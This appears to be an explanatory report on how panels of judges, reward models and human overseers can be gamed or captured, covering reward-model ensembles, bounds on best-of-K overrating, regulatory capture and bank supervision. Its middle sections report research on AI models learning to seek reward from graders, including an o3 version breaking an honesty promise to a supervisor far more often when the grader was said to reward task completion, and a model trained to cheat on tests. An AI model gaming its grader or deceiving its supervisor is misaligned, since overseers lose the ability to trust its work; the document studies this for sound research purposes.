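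Eisenstein and colleagues found a limit to this in *Helping or herding?* (2023). Reward models that performed alike on familiar answers gave sharply different scores to the unfamiliar answers that optimisation produced. An ensemble held up better when its members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of learning from text) than when they differed only in the random choices made in the final stage of training. But even in the more varied ensembles, all the members shared some faults, and optimisation still exploited them.

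These studies showed that ensembles reduce gaming but don't eliminate it. They didn't establish how much protection a given amount of shared error removes, which is the question Afrin and Shihab address.

### How far the best of many answers is overrated

In this model, a judge's score for an answer has three parts: the answer's true quality, an offset for how generous the judge is on that question, and an error that varies with the answer. The offset is the same for every answer to the question, so it can't change which answer wins, but search can exploit the error.

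The error is itself the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every judge, and an individual part. With J judges, the variance of the average error is

v = Var(shared) + Var(individual)/J.

If each judge's error has a variance of 25 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the shared part has a variance of 10 and the individual part 15. Averaging five judges reduces the individual part to 3 and leaves the shared part at 10, so v is 13.

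Now suppose a developer generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score. Leaving offsets aside, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most

√(2v ln K).

The chosen answer's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors, so the proof only needs to limit the largest error. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. If large errors are no more common than under a normal curve of variance v, each term averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ is √(2 ln K/v), which gives the bound.

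The table applies the bound to 100 answers. Its last two columns give averages rather than limits, based on the assumptions that errors and true quality both follow normal curves and that true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Judges (K = 100) | Typical error of the average score | Bound on overrating | Average overrating | Average quality lost, compared with the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
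| One | 5.0 | 15.2 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| Five, independent | 2.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Five, correlation of 0.4 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

Five correlated judges are clearly better than one, but they give up about half of the improvement that independent judges would bring.

The difference is much larger when measured by the number of answers a developer would have to try. With one judge and 100 answers, the bound is 15.2 points. To reach the same bound with five independent judges, the developer would have to try ten billion answers, but if the judges have a correlation of 0.4, about 7,000 are enough. Even an unlimited number of judges at that correlation would raise the figure only to 100,000, which an automated search can manage.

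Afrin and Shihab checked the formula by simulating 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers. Average overrating never exceeded 56 percent of the bound, so the bound is conservative when its assumptions hold.

The assumptions are less cautious. A developer who notices that the judges overrate long answers will write longer ones, and the errors on those answers will no longer average zero. The bound covers a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors still meet the same conditions given everything the searcher has seen. Afrin and Shihab say it doesn't cover training in which this fails. In the normal-curve calculation, more search always improves the chosen answer on average, even if that answer is overrated, but Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually falls. Real reward models must therefore make larger errors on strange answers, or make them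 more often on bad ones, than the calculation allows.

### Results with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. On 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score from the five models was correct 10 percent of the time. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37 percent of the problems, so averaging usually failed to pick a correct answer when there was one. It still picked correct answers more often than the individual models did, by 2.8 percentage points on average (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8 points).

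None of the five other ways to combine or choose judges clearly beat the plain average. Taking the lowest score, for example, found a correct answer 10.8 percent of the time. This suggests that the choice of formula matters less than the errors the judges share. It doesn't overturn the results of Coste and colleagues, since choosing among 32 answers puts much less pressure on the judges than training does, and the model rarely produced a correct answer.

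An earlier test used four reward models from three families, which together were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using all four instead of one reduced overrating by 33 percent for one language model's answers and 46 percent for another's, but it reduced the loss of quality by only 10 and 16 percent. A panel can therefore reduce overrating without choosing much better answers. These comparisons involved one panel of each kind, so they are weaker evidence than the test on mathematics.

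### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot identify shared errors from the judges' scores alone. Suppose three judges give an answer 78, 80 and 82. Their errors are −2, 0 and 2 if the answer deserves 80, but 8, 10 and 12 if it deserves 70. The scores and the disagreement between the judges are the same in both cases.

The general proof works the same way. If we add any amount h to an answer's true quality and subtract h from every judge's error on that answer, every score stays the same. h can differ between answers, as long as it averages zero across them. We therefore can't distinguish the original qualities and errors from the shifted ones using only the scores, however many judges or answers there are.

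One way round this is to assume more about how the errors arise. A method called CARE does so by modelling the confusing features, such as length, that might influence several judges at once. Gorbett and colleagues' test for contradictions instead uses the outside fact that a claim and its opposite can't both be true.

This result also limits what a developer can achieve by discarding the cases on which judges disagree. Doing so removes many individual errors but keeps the answers that all the judges overrate, which are the ones a search is most likely to find. Gleave and Irving (2022) found something similar when they used disagreement between reward models to decide which examples people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to error. They thought this was partly because all their reward models came from the same underlying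 language model.

### Two external anchors

Measuring a shared error therefore requires an external anchor. This is usually a stronger judge from outside the panel, but that judge also makes mistakes. If the anchor's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, they add 16 to the variance of the panel's measured error, so a panel with a true error variance of 13 appears to have one of 29. The extra 16 looks exactly like an error the judges share, because the anchor's mistake on an answer shifts every judge's measured error by the same amount.

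Afrin and Shihab remove it with a second anchor. Call the panel's average error e and the two anchors' errors η₁ and η₂. Measured against one anchor, the panel's error is e − η₁, and against the other it is e − η₂. Multiplying the two gives

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂.

If the anchors' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the panel's errors, the last three terms average zero over many answers, leaving the average of e², which is the true 13. Comparing two answers to the same question also removes the offsets, since they affect both answers equally.

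If the anchors aren't independent, the method can badly underestimate the variance, which makes the panel look more reliable than it is. Suppose both anchors make exactly the error that the five judges share. The shared error then cancels out, and the method reports a variance of 3 instead of 13. Two more language models would therefore be poor anchors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a judge from outside the panel.

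The rankings of two learned anchors from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. On the open-ended questions, which have no exact check, one anchor tended to rank highly what the other ranked low.

The method also needs a lot of data, although in simulations it recovered the true variance almost exactly. On the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used the exact check as one anchor and a learned reward model as the other, and tried to use the result to guarantee a limit on how far the chosen answer could be overrated. With 80 pairs of answers, the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017, so the guarantee was no stronger than what the limits of the scoring scale already implied. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

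If a developer can check every answer exactly, it can choose the right ones and has little need for judges. The two-anchor method is more useful when exact checks are possible but too expensive to run on more than a sample. For example, an approval body could follow some of the drugs it approves for ten years and use the results to measure the errors that all its evaluators missed.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

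This kind of search finds specific errors in individual judges. During training, a capable AI model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that does what its developers intend.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. The more the copies differ in behaviour afterwards, the more the model depends on its beliefs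 about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, since the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent if they said it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

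Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late version was simply better at absorbing documents of any kind. They used preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

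Training that directly rewarded cheating had a larger effect. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to produce the effect.

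### Whether varied evaluators prevent it

Varying the evaluators is a sensible response to gaming that depends on one evaluator's quirks. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run right. Moving the coin would expose this mistake, because running right would no longer earn a reward. But if a model has learned to work out what each grader rewards, it can do the same with a new grader. It will score well wherever it guesses correctly, so training won't penalise this strategy.

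More variety could even make this habit more likely. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes this based on a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a fuller framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. They hope these measurements will help researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

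Using a variety of graders could favour reward-seeking, as a small calculation shows. Suppose training has 100 rounds, and a strategy becomes 1.1 times as common in each round that rewards it. One strategy is a trick that fools only one grader. The other is reward-seeking, the habit of working out what any grader rewards. The trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If the grader it fools marks all 100 rounds, both strategies grow at the same rate and the trick keeps its lead. If ten graders mark ten rounds each, the trick grows by a factor of 2.6 and reward-seeking by a factor of almost 14,000, so reward-seeking ends up about five times as common as the trick.

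Like grader-pleasing, honest work is a strategy that works everywhere, so variety gives both an advantage over tricks. How much grader-pleasing gains on honest work depends on how often the graders are wrong. If they always reward the right behaviour, neither strategy gains on the other. If they reward the wrong behaviour in 10 of the 100 rounds, grader-pleasing gains by a factor of 2.6, whether one grader made all ten mistakes or ten graders made one each.

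Dividing tasks among different graders leaves the number of wrong rewards the same, but having several graders score every answer can reduce it. If three independent graders are each wrong 10 percent of the time and the majority decides, the panel rewards the wrong behaviour in about 2.8 rounds out of 100, and grader-pleasing gains by a factor of only 1.3. If the three always make the same mistakes, the factor is 2.6 again.

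## The cost of capturing one overseer or several

A reward-seeking model adapts to its grader's standard without changing the grader. A company with enough money, friends or expertise may be able to change its overseer instead. How hard this is depends on how many overseers the company has to win over and whether winning over one makes the others easier to win over.

### Stigler's theory and quieter forms of capture

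The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry can acquire regulation by giving politicians the votes and campaign money they want. In return, the government can keep out competitors and hold up prices. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) summarise this view in *Inconsistent Regulators* as the claim that regulation mainly benefits insiders.

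The public tends to lose this contest because its losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule earns one company $8 million a year and costs each of a million customers $10. The customers lose $2 million more than the company gains, but none of them would spend more than $10 to fight the rule, while the company could spend millions to keep it.

In Stigler's theory, capture requires an overseer, or a politician above it, who wants something the industry can give. Other forms of capture don't require this. An evaluator who gets every test result from the developer may learn to ask only the questions the developer can answer. People who understand an industry well enough to judge it have often worked there, and may hope to work there again. After years of reading the same journals and attending the same conferences as the developer's staff, an evaluator may come to regard the developer's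 opinions as common sense, which some scholars call cultural capture. By Carpenter and Moss's test, none of this is capture unless the industry brings it about deliberately, but a developer can use each kind of dependence by choosing which data to share, whom to hire and which conferences to pay for.

When a body has several overseers, the number captured depends largely on the method. Bribing one of five evaluators does not influence the other four, but a course that all five attend may influence them all.

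### Five evaluators and an interested party

Suppose an interested party tries to capture each of the approval body's five evaluators, with an independent 0.2 probability of success each time, and the evaluators it fails to capture vote correctly. The party captures exactly three evaluators 5.12 percent of the time, four 0.64 percent and all five 0.03 percent, so it controls a majority 5.8 percent of the time.

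| Approvals needed | Party can obtain a false approval | Party can block a good product |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, working alone | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

If any one of five evaluators can approve a product, the system is far easier to exploit than one with a single evaluator. If all five must approve, a developer will almost never obtain a false approval by capturing evaluators, but a rival who wants to keep a good product off the market succeeds 67 percent of the time. When approval takes k votes out of n, a party must capture k evaluators to force an approval and n − k + 1 to block one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes approvals harder to force but easier to block. Raising k also makes honest evaluators less likely to approve a bad product by mistake but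 more likely to reject a good one.

Requiring a majority helps only if each evaluator is more likely than not to resist capture. If the party captures each one independently with probability 0.6, it controls a majority of five 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single evaluator. By Condorcet's theorem, adding more evaluators then increases the party's chance of control.

The evaluators' independence matters just as much. If each evaluator's risk stays at 20 percent but half of it comes from something that captures all five together, such as a common source of funding, the party controls a majority 11 percent of the time instead of 5.8. Under the unanimous rule, the party's chance of obtaining a false approval rises much more, from 0.03 percent to 10 percent. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case, because a method that influences one copy will probably influence all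 of them.

A real party would also target the cheapest evaluators. Suppose the five evaluators would give in for $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. A false approval would cost $10,000 if any one of them can grant it, $60,000 if it takes three and $150,000 if it takes all five. A lone evaluator picked at random would cost $30,000 on average. These prices would probably change with the structure. A sole evaluator's approval is worth more because it settles the matter, but on Hamilton's argument the public also watches that evaluator more closely.

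### Why some systems need more honest members

Computer scientists have a similar problem with machines that may break or come under an attacker's control. They usually ask how many machines a system needs if up to f of them may behave in the worst possible way. If a counter that everyone trusts collects every machine's answer and announces the majority answer, the system needs 2f + 1 machines, because at least f + 1 will work correctly and outvote the rest. With such a counter, a panel of five evaluators can therefore tolerate the capture of two.

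Without a trusted counter, the machines have to settle on an answer by exchanging messages, and a captured machine can send conflicting messages to the others. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, after a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined the generals of a Byzantine army trying to agree on a plan when some of them were traitors. In the basic version, tolerating f captured machines takes 3f + 1 machines in total, so five machines can tolerate only one captured machine, and tolerating two takes seven.

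Anna, one of three evaluators, has inspected a product and has to report her finding to the other two, Ben and Carla. She tells Ben "safe", but Carla tells him that Anna said "unsafe" to her. Either Anna gave them different answers or Carla is lying, and Ben receives the same messages in both cases. A fourth evaluator, David, breaks the tie. If Carla is the liar, Ben and David each hear "safe" from Anna and from each other. If Anna is the liar and told only Carla "unsafe", then Ben, Carla and David each end up with two reports of "safe" and one of "unsafe", so they still agree.

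Signatures that nobody can forge would solve Ben's problem, because Carla could no longer invent a message from Anna. If messages also always arrive on time, the honest evaluators need only be a majority. If messages can be delayed, a majority is not enough. An evaluator can't wait for every reply, because f captured colleagues might never answer, so it has to decide after n − f replies. But the missing colleagues may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies it has could be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, which again requires at least 3f + 1 evaluators.

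These thresholds assume that at most f members are captured, but do not give the probability of that. If the party captures each member with probability 0.2, it captures more than two of seven 15 percent of the time, so seven evaluators without a trusted counter are only slightly safer than one evaluator alone. In a very large group, the capture rate must stay below a third without a trusted counter and below a half with one.

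The counter is another target, though. If the party can capture the counter 10 percent of the time, five evaluators and their counter also fail about 15 percent of the time. An approval body can reduce this risk with little effort by publishing signed verdicts, so that anyone can check the count.

### Splitting what regulators know

A government can also divide a regulator's work so that nobody sees all of it. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue that this can limit capture even if every regulator would take a bribe.

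Their argument assumes that regulators are self-interested and will make a private deal with the firm if they gain from it. The firm knows things about itself that the government does not, such as how low its costs are. A regulator can find these out, and the firm gains if the regulator keeps quiet. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to make a truthful report worth at least as much to the regulator as the firm's bribe. Economists call such an arrangement collusion-proof, and it is expensive when the firm has a lot to hide.

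If the government splits the monitoring between two regulators, each discovers only part of what the firm is hiding. Neither knows exactly how much its silence is worth to the firm, because that depends on what the other regulator has found and reported. Laffont and Martimort assume that each regulator makes a "safe" offer, which the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. A safe offer has to be low, so the government can outbid it more cheaply.

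Suppose a firm has low costs at two plants. Hiding both facts from the government is worth $10 million to it, and hiding only one is worth $2 million. A single regulator who knows both facts can ask the firm for up to $10 million to stay silent, and the government has to match that. With one regulator for each plant, silence about the first plant is worth $8 million to the firm if the second regulator is also silent, but only $2 million if the second one reports. Each regulator can safely ask for only $2 million, so the government can keep both honest for $4 million. If hiding each fact were worth $5 million whether or not the other was hidden, splitting the work would save nothing.

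The result depends heavily on the offers being safe. A greedier regulator might ask for $8 million and gamble that its colleague is silent too, and the government would then have to pay more for honesty. Laffont and Martimort say their result holds under different assumptions about the firm's preferences and the order of events, as long as the offers are safe. The regulators also have to keep their findings from each other, since two who pool what they know can bargain as one. That secrecy is awkward for safety work, where an overseer often needs all the information to recognise a danger.

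Changing an organisation's structure does not always change its exposure to collusion. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models a principal whose supervisor and agent can collude, and derives an equivalence between centralised and decentralised forms of the organisation. The model has only one supervisor, so it does not contradict the case for two. But it suggests that the protection comes from dividing the information, and that delegating decisions may not provide it.

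### Local and national capture

Many countries divide oversight by territory, with one body for each district. If an interested party captures each of five local bodies independently with probability 0.2, at least one district loses its protection 67 percent of the time, and all five do 0.03 percent of the time. A national body with the same probability of capture leaves all five districts unprotected 20 percent of the time. On average, one district in five is unprotected under either arrangement, so the averages differ only if local bodies are easier or harder to capture than a national one.

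The traditional view, which goes back to *The Federalist*, is that local governments are easier to capture than national ones. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), Bardhan and Mookherjee tested the logic of this view with a model of elections between two parties. Informed voters judge the parties partly by their policies, while campaign spending sways the rest. Rich citizens are the best informed, and some of them fund a lobby that gives money to parties in return for favourable policies.

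In an election for one district, each party gives a poor citizen's welfare a weight equal to the informed share of the poor. A rich citizen's welfare gets the weight

a + ℓχG.

Here a is the informed share of the rich, ℓ is the share of the rich who pay into the lobby, G is the party's chance of winning, and χ is how effectively campaign money wins votes. The value of χ rises with the number of uninformed voters. If every voter were informed, χ would be zero and everyone would count equally.

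Suppose 60 percent of a district's voters are poor, 30 percent are middle-income and 10 percent are rich, and that 20, 50 and 80 percent of these groups, respectively, are informed. Let χ equal the uninformed share of all voters, which is 0.65, and let half the rich pay into the lobby. A party with an even chance of winning then gives a rich citizen 4.8 times the weight of a poor one. In a safe seat, where the party has a 90 percent chance, the ratio is 5.5, because a likely winner attracts more of the lobby's money. If half of the poor were informed, the ratio in the even contest would fall to 1.8.

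Bardhan and Mookherjee find that local and national governments are equally captured under four conditions: the districts are identical and their votes swing together, national elections go to the majority, voters are equally informed at both levels, and the rich are equally well organised at both. Relaxing these conditions can make either level more captured than the other.

Local capture is worse if national politics gets more media attention, so that voters know more about it, or if the rich find it harder to organise across the country. It is also worse if each party has its own strongholds, because every local election is then one-sided even though the national one is close.

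National capture can be worse than local capture if local swings make local results harder to predict, because lobbies then have less reason to back the local favourite. National campaigns can also move money to wherever it buys the most votes, usually unequal districts with many uninformed voters, so a lobby's money is worth more in a national election than in the average local one. In the simplest version of this case, the national government is as captured as the most captured local one. If extra spending in a district brings fewer and fewer votes, the national level of capture falls between the local levels, so decentralisation increases capture in unequal districts and reduces it in equal ones. Coalition government also limits national capture, according to the longer essay *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments*.

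When the paper presenting this model was written, there was little evidence to settle how prone local bodies are to capture. The paper cites a study of a school programme in Bangladesh, which found that aid missed its intended recipients less often when local bodies distributed it. The model is about governments, not regulators, but local regulators usually answer to local governments, and the model shows why no general rule about local capture is likely to hold.

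Sometimes the government itself has an interest in weak oversight. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, mostly used for surveillance and policing, in countries from the US to China. Centralised systems under executive control, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, many parties shared responsibility, which made it hard to hold any of them to account. Reducing an industry's influence over an overseer may give ministers more influence over it, though six hand-picked cases cannot show which arrangement governments abuse more often.

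### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks chartered (licensed) by a state answer to both a local supervisor, the state's banking department, and a central one. The central supervisor is the Federal Reserve for banks that have joined its system and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began taking turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller ones. Each examination produces a rating from 1 (best) to 5, called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

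Banks can choose their charter, so a lenient agency might attract a different kind of bank. The rotation between state and federal examiners largely avoids this problem because it follows a set schedule. Agarwal and colleagues used it to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks between 1996 and 2011.

Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. The Federal Reserve made 76 percent of the downgrades at banks where it alternated with a state examiner, and the FDIC made 65 percent at banks where it did so. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and, in a 2013 version of the paper, was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Under federal supervision, banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits. Some banks began to adjust before the federal examiners arrived, which would make the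 measured gap in ratings smaller than the true gap.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the states' professional association, objected strongly. CSBS (2012) wrote to the researchers that state and federal examiners share information, attend each other's meetings with banks and usually agree on the rating in joint examinations, so it was a mistake to treat a rating as the work of one agency. It also complained that the paper opened with the collapse of Washington Mutual, which no state supervised, and pointed out that the FDIC had raised ratings more often than the states as well as lowering them. Above all, it rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be the right one, arguing that state examiners know local conditions and that a national agency may apply the same approach to regions with very different economies.

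Cooperation between examiners cannot easily explain a large gap in their ratings, because consulting each other should make the ratings more alike. The objection about harshness is much stronger, because strict supervisors can be wrong as well as lenient ones. The CSBS noted that federal agencies had never classed the largest banks they rescued in the financial crisis as problem banks.

Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that leniency was harmful. States that were more lenient than the federal agencies had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government's emergency loans. In the 2013 version, a bank was 40 percent more likely to become a problem bank if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that leniency caused the failures. The best number of failing banks also may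 not be zero. Still, it would be surprising if the state ratings were more accurate than the federal ones.

### Was it capture?

In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues suggested that capture might explain part of the state examiners' leniency. Banks pay state supervisors fees in proportion to the banks' assets, and state examiners were especially lenient with large banks. States with more long-serving examiners also seemed more lenient, which might mean that the examiners had grown too close to the banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) called the suggestion of capture unsubstantiated and insulting.

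The 2013 version tested this explanation against two others: that state supervisors care more about the local economy, and that they lack money and skill.

| Possible cause | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the local economy | Unemployment one standard deviation higher | States about 50% more lenient relative to federal agencies |
| Concern for the local economy | House-price growth one standard deviation lower | About 20% more lenient |
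| Lack of skill | Examiner quality one standard deviation lower | About 25% more lenient |
| Lack of money | Training budget one standard deviation lower | About 10% more lenient |
| Corruption | Convictions of officials, integrity rankings, quality of institutions | No relationship |
| Hope of a job in finance | Share of examiners who later moved to the financial sector | More lenient where fewer moved |

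Experienced examiners now appeared stricter, which reversed the earlier result. The version published in 2014 reports "no support for regulator self-interest" as a cause of the leniency.

These tests count against bribery and the hope of a better job, but they are weaker evidence about subtler forms of capture. A state's conviction rate is a poor measure of whether its bank examiners have absorbed the bankers' outlook. The researchers also used moves into finance to measure both examiner quality and the revolving door, so a state whose examiners rarely leave may have weak examiners, as they suggest, or examiners who are comfortable with the banks they know. Still, their result fits other evidence that moving between government and industry does not always make people lenient. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and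 found stricter enforcement among those who had moved between the two sectors.

Concern for local jobs is not capture if nobody in the industry has encouraged it, and a state's voters may want it. But the federal insurance fund pays when a bank fails, so a state gets most of the benefit of keeping a weak bank open and bears only part of the cost. Concern for local jobs also made state supervisors most lenient in bad times, when banks were most likely to need correction.

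### Judging together or taking turns

Before the rotation, both supervisors examined a bank in the same period. Agarwal and colleagues compared state banks with similar national banks and thrifts for two years before and after the change. Once the supervisors took turns, the state banks received better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Their costs also fell, which was the law's purpose.

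The researchers assume that the stricter supervisor prevailed when both were present, which is plausible because a bank had to satisfy both. A joint examination then works like a rule requiring unanimous approval, and taking turns works like dividing the files. Suppose a federal examiner overlooks a serious problem 10 percent of the time and a state examiner 40 percent of the time. If they err independently, a joint examination misses the problem 4 percent of the time. If they take turns, the problem is overlooked in 25 percent of examinations on average, which is worse than having the federal examiner every year. Two overseers therefore protect against a captured or lenient colleague only if they judge the same conduct and the stricter one can act on what it finds.

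### Moving supervision to the centre in Europe

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 130 of the euro area's largest banks, which held some 85 percent of its banking assets. National authorities kept supervising the smaller ones. The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team that includes national staff, but the team's leader cannot come from the bank's home country.

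*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studied 43 German banks that use their own models to judge how risky their loans are. The models give each loan a risk weight, and the bank must hold more capital against loans with higher weights. Supervisors approve the models and can demand more cautious ones. The ECB took over supervision of 29 of the banks, and the German authorities kept the other 14. Many companies borrowed from banks in both groups, so the researchers could compare how different banks rated the same borrower.

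After the move, risk weights for the same borrower rose by 7.1 percentage points more at the ECB's banks than at the others. Loan losses did not change in the same way, so the banks had not simply taken on worse loans. The researchers also compared banks of similar size and found higher risk weights where the supervisory team had fewer German members, which makes it less likely that bank size explains the result.

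Before the move, larger banks received favourable treatment. Their risk weights for the same borrower were 8.2 percentage points lower than those of smaller banks, although their losses were slightly higher. The difference disappeared under the ECB. Haselmann and colleagues reasoned that supervisors trying to protect the economy would have favoured troubled banks, while supervisors hoping for jobs or facing heavy lobbying would have favoured large ones. They found no special treatment of troubled banks, so they concluded that self-interest was the better explanation.

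The German and American findings are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. American state supervisors were also more lenient with larger banks, by about 30 percent for each standard deviation in size. Agarwal and colleagues pointed out that this could reflect capture, concern for the economy, because large banks lend and employ more, or a lack of skill, because large banks are harder to understand. The same alternatives apply in Germany. Both studies are good evidence that a more distant supervisor was stricter, but weaker evidence about why the local one was more lenient.

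Distance can also make supervision less effective. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) lists a broader view of the banking system and economies of scale among the advantages of a central supervisor, and a lack of specialisation and distance from banks among its drawbacks. Haselmann and colleagues found signs of these drawbacks. They measured how well each group's models separated borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for banks that stayed with the German authorities, but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for the larger banks with mostly ECB-led teams. The fall was small, and the larger banks' models still performed better, but they did not improve as the other banks' models did.

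Other studies of the euro area support parts of this account. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, used loan records from 15 European credit registers and found that central supervision reduced lending to risky firms but increased it to firms that had kept up with their payments. If the new supervisor had only been harsher, good borrowers would probably have lost credit too. *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026) used data from 2010 to 2021 and found steadier loan growth at banks supervised by the ECB.

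Some of the risky lending, however, moved to banks that the ECB did not supervise. In Germany, banks under the ECB cut their lending to the same company by about 10 percent compared with banks under national supervision, and the shift was strongest for risky borrowers. Smaller banks, which the German authorities still supervised, also ended up with almost all of the risky corporate bonds. A small bank is easier to close if it fails, but it may be worse at managing such risks, and the supervisor that had been more lenient now oversaw most of those risks.

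## When the overseen party chooses its overseer

Germany's riskier loans ended up under the more lenient supervisor without anyone having to influence a supervisor. Similarly, a company that can pick its own overseer doesn't need to capture any of the approval body's five evaluators if it can consult all five and use the most favourable verdict.

### Five honest graders, one published grade

Suppose a product deserves 70 points out of 100, and its developer sends it to five graders. All five are honest, and each one's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer publishes only the highest grade.

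If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the highest of five grades is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. The published grade therefore averages 75.8, even though no grader is biased. The same thing happens when one evaluator scores many versions of a product, except that here the developer searches among evaluators rather than versions.

| Graders the developer asks | Average overrating of the best grade | Chance that the best grade reaches 75 |
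|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 29% |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 58% |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 82% |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 97% |

With a pass mark of 75, this product should fail. A single grader would pass it by mistake 16 percent of the time. If the developer could choose among five grades, it would pass 58 percent of the time, but if the developer had to publish the average of all five, it would pass only 1.3 percent of the time. Five graders can therefore protect the public much better or much worse than one, depending on who decides which grades count.

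A developer who can hide refusals needs only one approval, whatever the official voting rule. The graders' independence then helps the developer. The best of five grades is on average 5.8 points too high if the graders' errors are independent, but 4.5 points too high if the errors have a correlation of 0.4, because the grades differ less.

Readers can correct for the bias if they know how many graders the developer asked. Subtracting 5.8 points from the best of five grades leaves a typical error of 3.3 points, compared with 5 for a single grade and 2.2 for the average of all five. But a published 76 looks the same whether it is the only grade or the best of five. Without other information, a reader should estimate the product's quality at 76 in the first case and about 70 in the second.

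### Shopping for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the borrower that issues a bond has usually paid for its rating. Many people blamed this conflict of interest for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, but Skreta and Veldkamp asked why a decades-old arrangement would cause trouble only then.

In a 2009 model of credit ratings, every agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value. The issuer sees the ratings privately and chooses which to publish, and investors take the published rating at face value. The issuer gains more from shopping around when the agencies disagree more, and they disagree more about complex assets. An ordinary company bond gets much the same rating from every agency. A security built from thousands of mortgages is harder to value, so its ratings vary more and the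 best one is worth looking for.

Suppose each extra point on a rating raises an asset's price by $100,000, and a second rating costs $100,000. The higher of two independent ratings is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value. If the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing the higher rating gains the issuer only $56,000, so it buys one rating, which is unbiased. If the asset is more complex and the standard deviation is 5 points, the gain is $282,000, so the issuer buys two ratings and publishes one that is 2.8 points too high on average. Ratings therefore become inflated once assets are complex enough, even if the agencies don't change how they work.

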